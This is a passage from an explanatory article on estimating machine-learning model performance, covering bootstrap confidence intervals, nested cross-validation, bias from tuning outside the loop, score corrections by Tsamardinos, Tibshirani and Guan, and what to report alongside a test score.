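If the model gets 1,720 of the 2,000 test examples right, its accuracy is 86 percent, with an interval from 84.5 to 87.5. With only 200 test examples, the interval would run from 81.2 to 90.8.

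When a metric has no simple formula for its confidence interval, another method is needed, such as the bootstrap, which resamples the test predictions as bagging resamples training data and recalculates the metric each time. *MS-MLB* (2026), a benchmark for classifying multiple sclerosis from blood data, uses 2,000 resamples for the area under the ROC curve. It warns that the interval describes one particular test split and does not replace validation on outside data.

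A developer who dislikes the result and changes the model needs new test data. If the developer scored five equally good final versions on the 2,000 examples and published the best result, the published score would be about 0.9 points too high on average, assuming the versions made independent mistakes. The developer can publish test scores for both the ensemble and the best single model, as long as they decided beforehand which one to use.

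### Nested cross-validation

With 1,000 examples, a test set of 200 would give an interval of about ±5.5 points for a model that is right 80 percent of the time, and would take a fifth of the data away from training and tuning. Nested cross-validation uses every example as test data once. It uses cross-validation both to choose a model and to assess it. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone was the first to distinguish these two uses clearly.

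With 5 outer parts, 5 inner parts and 50 configurations, it works as follows:

1. Divide the 1,000 examples into five outer parts of 200.
2. Set one outer part aside, and divide the other 800 examples into five inner parts of 160.
3. Cross-validate all 50 configurations on the inner parts. This takes 250 model fits, each on 640 examples.
4. Retrain the best configuration on all 800 examples, which takes one more fit.
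5. Score that model on the 200 examples set aside.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer parts, and average the five scores.
7. To produce the model for actual use, run the same search on all 1,000 examples, which takes another 251 fits.

The total is 6 × 251 = 1,506 fits, or (K + 1)(LC + 1) for K outer parts, L inner parts and C configurations. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) gives K × L × C, here 1,250, because it counts only the fits in the inner searches. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis (2018), in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*, reuse the four remaining outer parts as inner parts, which reduces the total to K²C + K + 1 = 1,256.

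Every choice that depends on the data must be made inside the outer loop. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists preprocessing, feature selection, hyperparameters, decision thresholds and the choice between families of models as such choices. The ensemble must also be built inside the loop, in step 4. For each outer part, the developer ranks the configurations, selects the members and fits the weights using only inner predictions for the 800 examples. They then retrain the members on those 800 and score the combined predictions on the other 200. With ten members, the total rises to 6 × 260 = 1,560 fits.

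The procedure suggested earlier for building an ensemble from 1,000 examples ended with a check that takes less compute than nested cross-validation because it repeats only the selection, using stored predictions. This check doesn't fully separate selection from testing. When one of the five parts is used for testing, the models that made the stored predictions for the other four have trained on it, so its labels could still influence the selection slightly. Nested cross-validation prevents this by retraining every model without the test part.

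### What the nested score describes

The five outer rounds may choose five different configurations or ensembles, and none of the five resulting models is the one the developer will use. Tsamardinos and colleagues explain that cross-validation assesses the learning method, not the model it returns. *Estimating misclassification error* warns against using cross-validation to estimate the fixed error of one trained classifier. A nested score of 82 percent therefore means that searching and training this way on 800 examples from this population produces models that are right about 82 percent of the time on average. The final model trains on 1,000 examples, so it will usually be slightly better.

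The spread of the five outer scores is a poor guide to the uncertainty. The outer training sets overlap heavily, and *Validating the validation* cites simulations in which the standard error across folds considerably understated the real error. Nested cross-validation also can't correct for wrong labels, an unrepresentative sample, or patients who appear in more than one outer part.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) uses five outer and five inner folds. The plan is to check the results from one sample of 2,121 people against those from a second sample of the same size and, if they are similar, to repeat the whole procedure on all 4,242.

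### Tuning outside the loop

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias on artificial datasets, each with 40 samples, 20 from each class, and 6,000 variables of random noise. Every classifier therefore had a true error of 50 percent. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation on at least 1,000 such datasets. The best settings had an average cross-validation error of 37.8 percent for shrunken centroids, which assign a sample to the class with the nearer average, and 41.7 percent for support vector machines. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 points too low.

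Nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2 percent for the shrunken centroids. Varma and Simon attribute the extra 4.2 points above 50 percent to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but the data were pure noise, so more training data would not change the true error. A more likely cause is that their outer loop left out one sample at a time, so the average for that sample's class came from 19 samples and the average for the other class from 20. The average of 19 is noisier, so it tends to lie slightly further from the left-out sample, which makes the classifier more likely to choose the wrong class. Leaving out larger groups with equal numbers from each class avoids this.

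Cawley and Talbot found smaller biases on their 13 benchmark datasets, using a classifier with only two hyperparameters. They compared tuning afresh within each fold with the common shortcut of tuning once on all the data and then cross-validating with the settings fixed. The shortcut gave a lower error estimate on all 13 datasets. The largest difference was on breast cancer data, where the shortcut's estimate was 26.3 percent instead of 27.5.

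Cawley and Talbot also tested a shortcut that many published studies had used on these benchmarks. Each benchmark comes with up to 100 predefined splits into training and test data. Researchers tuned the settings on the first five splits and used the median of each setting for every split. This lowered the reported error on 11 of the 13 datasets, including by 1.0 points on heart disease data. One cause was that some training examples in the first five splits were test examples in others. But the bias remained on artificial data with no overlap, because the median of five tuning runs is more reliable than the single run a real developer would have.

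Such biases can change which method appears best. Cawley and Talbot found no statistically significant difference between three classifiers when they tuned each one properly inside each split. When they scored one with the median shortcut and the other two properly, that one appeared significantly better than both. Using the shortcut for all three was also unfair, because it helped most when the tuning was noisiest and so hid the weakness of the least reliable selection method.

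*Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (Cory-Wright, 2025) reports larger gaps on 13 regression datasets. The selected model's cross-validation error averaged 12.3 percent below its test error for sparse regression and 10.3 percent below for decision trees. A procedure with an outer loop gave estimates 5.8 percent above the test error for sparse regression and 0.2 percent above for decision trees. This procedure also favoured stable models, so the outer loop may not explain the whole change.

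### When ordinary cross-validation is enough

Wainer and Cawley (2018) conclude that nested cross-validation is often unnecessary for choosing between learning algorithms (*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*). They compared two ways of choosing among 12 algorithms on 115 two-class datasets. One picked the algorithm with the best nested score, and the other picked the algorithm whose best settings had the highest ordinary cross-validation score.

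The two approaches led to the same algorithm 62 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when the only candidates were random forests, support vector machines and gradient-boosted trees. The difference in test accuracy between the chosen algorithms was usually smaller than the error in the nested estimates. Wainer and Cawley treat differences of that size as irrelevant in practice, although a difference too small to measure on one dataset could still matter to someone who makes many such choices.

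Wainer and Cawley's argument holds if selection inflates all the algorithms' scores by similar amounts. The algorithms they tested had at most three hyperparameters each, and they are less confident about comparisons in which one method has many more hyperparameters than another. Even in their study, gradient-boosted trees ranked first by ordinary score but third by nested score, possibly because they had one more hyperparameter than their two closest rivals. Wainer and Cawley therefore do not extend their advice to scientists who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. They also agree that the winner's ordinary score is biased, so their advice does not justify publishing that score as the winner's expected performance.

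*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent correct answers, concludes that tuning did not inflate its results. The ordinary score, measured as the area under the ROC curve, was 0.005 higher than the nested score for one language model and 0.026 lower for another. However, the ordinary score came from a single fixed setting rather than the best of the ten settings searched, so the comparison could hardly have revealed inflation caused by picking the best setting.

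### Correcting the score without more training

Tsamardinos and colleagues avoid the extra fits by repeating only the selection. Their method starts from a table of out-of-fold predictions, with one row for each example and one column for each configuration:

1. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random with replacement.
2. Find the configuration that does best on the drawn rows.
3. Score it on the rows that were not drawn.
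4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and average the scores from step 3.

The middle 95 percent of those scores serves as a confidence interval. The developer with 50 configurations needs no model fits beyond the 251 that ordinary tuning requires.

In simulations with 20 to 1,000 examples, the winner's uncorrected accuracy was up to 17 points too high. The corrected estimate was slightly too low. On average it was 1.3 points lower than the estimate from nested cross-validation, and the largest gap was 3.4 points, with 20 examples. One reason may be that each round selects a configuration using only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, so it tends to pick a slightly worse one. On samples of 20 to 500 examples from nine real datasets, both methods had little bias, though the correction was too optimistic for two of the datasets at some sample sizes.

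An older correction by Tibshirani and Tibshirani also needs no extra fits, but it can fail badly on small folds. It subtracts the lowest error of any configuration in each fold from the winner's error in that fold, then adds the average difference to the winner's overall error. If every fold contains one example, some configuration will probably get each example right, making the lowest error zero in every fold, so the correction doubles the winner's error. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that it could turn an error of 70 percent into an impossible 140 percent.

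The intervals from the bootstrap correction also performed well in testing. Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML*, tuned 766 configurations on 50 or 500 examples from 11 datasets, 100 times each. They calculated a lower limit that the true performance should exceed 95 percent of the time. The true performance exceeded the corrected limit in 92 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the dataset. When they ignored the selection by bootstrapping only the winner's predictions, it exceeded the limit in 28 to 90 percent. With 50 examples, however, a valid limit could be loose, on average up to 0.24 below the true area under the ROC curve. Most of the researchers work for JADBio, whose commercial software applies this correction by default.

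Guan takes a different approach, which makes the selection and the estimate independent of each other. Let Q be the list of validation errors, and let z be random noise with the same covariance as the chance errors in Q. Leaving out a small technical term, Guan uses two altered lists:

- Q + √α × z to choose the winner,
- Q − z/√α to estimate its error.

If V is the shared covariance, the chance errors in the two lists have covariance V − (√α/√α)V = 0. For normal variables, this makes them independent, so a model with a lucky score in the first list is no more likely to have one in the second. Guan sets α to 0.1, which adds only 10 percent to the variance of the scores used for selection but makes a single estimate very noisy. The method therefore averages the estimates from 100 random draws of z.

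A second method by Guan does not change which candidate wins. It splits the validation examples into two halves, finds the best candidate on each half and measures how much worse that candidate does on the other half. It then divides the average difference by √2, because the full set is twice as large as each half, and adds the result to the winner's error. The table gives average errors in percent from Guan's simulations.

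| Simulation | Uncorrected | Two halves | Random noise | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, 2,000 useless variables | 44.5 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 |
| 100 examples, 10 useful variables | 7.1 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| 100 examples, 10 useful variables among 2,000 | 35.9 | 40.6 | 40.2 | 40.8 |
| 40 examples, 100 useful variables among 1,000 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

These simulations used cross-validation, so the method compared folds instead of halves. The last column is for the ordinary winner. The models chosen with added noise had true errors within 0.3 points of the ordinary winner's. In the simulations for which Guan reports coverage, intervals meant to contain the true error 90 percent of the time did so 87 to 97 percent of the time.

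All these corrections assume independent examples and a list of candidates fixed in advance. Guan's theory also assumes a large validation set, and the two-halves method requires each candidate to be either almost as good as the best or clearly worse. Paraschakis and colleagues say it is unclear whether an adaptive search biases the bootstrap correction. After Bayesian optimisation or a search by an AI agent, nested cross-validation or an untouched test set is safer. The bootstrap correction could in principle work for ensembles, by rebuilding the ensemble from the drawn rows each time, but Tsamardinos and colleagues tested it only for choosing a single configuration.

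### What to publish with the score

Paraschakis and colleagues include a conference checklist for research on automated machine learning. It covers data splits, search spaces, tuning, repeated runs, uncertainty and computing resources, but not how often the researchers used the test set. For the developer with 10,000 examples, a complete account might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
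| Candidates | 200 configurations with 10 checkpoints each, plus 30 from an abandoned earlier search |
| Data | 6,000 training, 2,000 validation and 2,000 test examples, one per patient, split at random |
| Search method | Bayesian optimisation using validation log loss |
| Selection rule | Greedy ensemble selection by log loss, 20 picks, weights from pick counts |
| Validation accuracy | 87.9 percent, on the data used for selection |
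| Uses of the test set | One, after the last choice |
| Test accuracy | 86.0 percent, 95 percent interval 84.5 to 87.5 |

The reported number of candidates should count checkpoints, random seeds and failed attempts. If the developer used the test set more than once, the report should give every test score and describe what changed between tests. For nested cross-validation, it should give the number of outer and inner folds and list the choices the developer repeated inside the outer loop.
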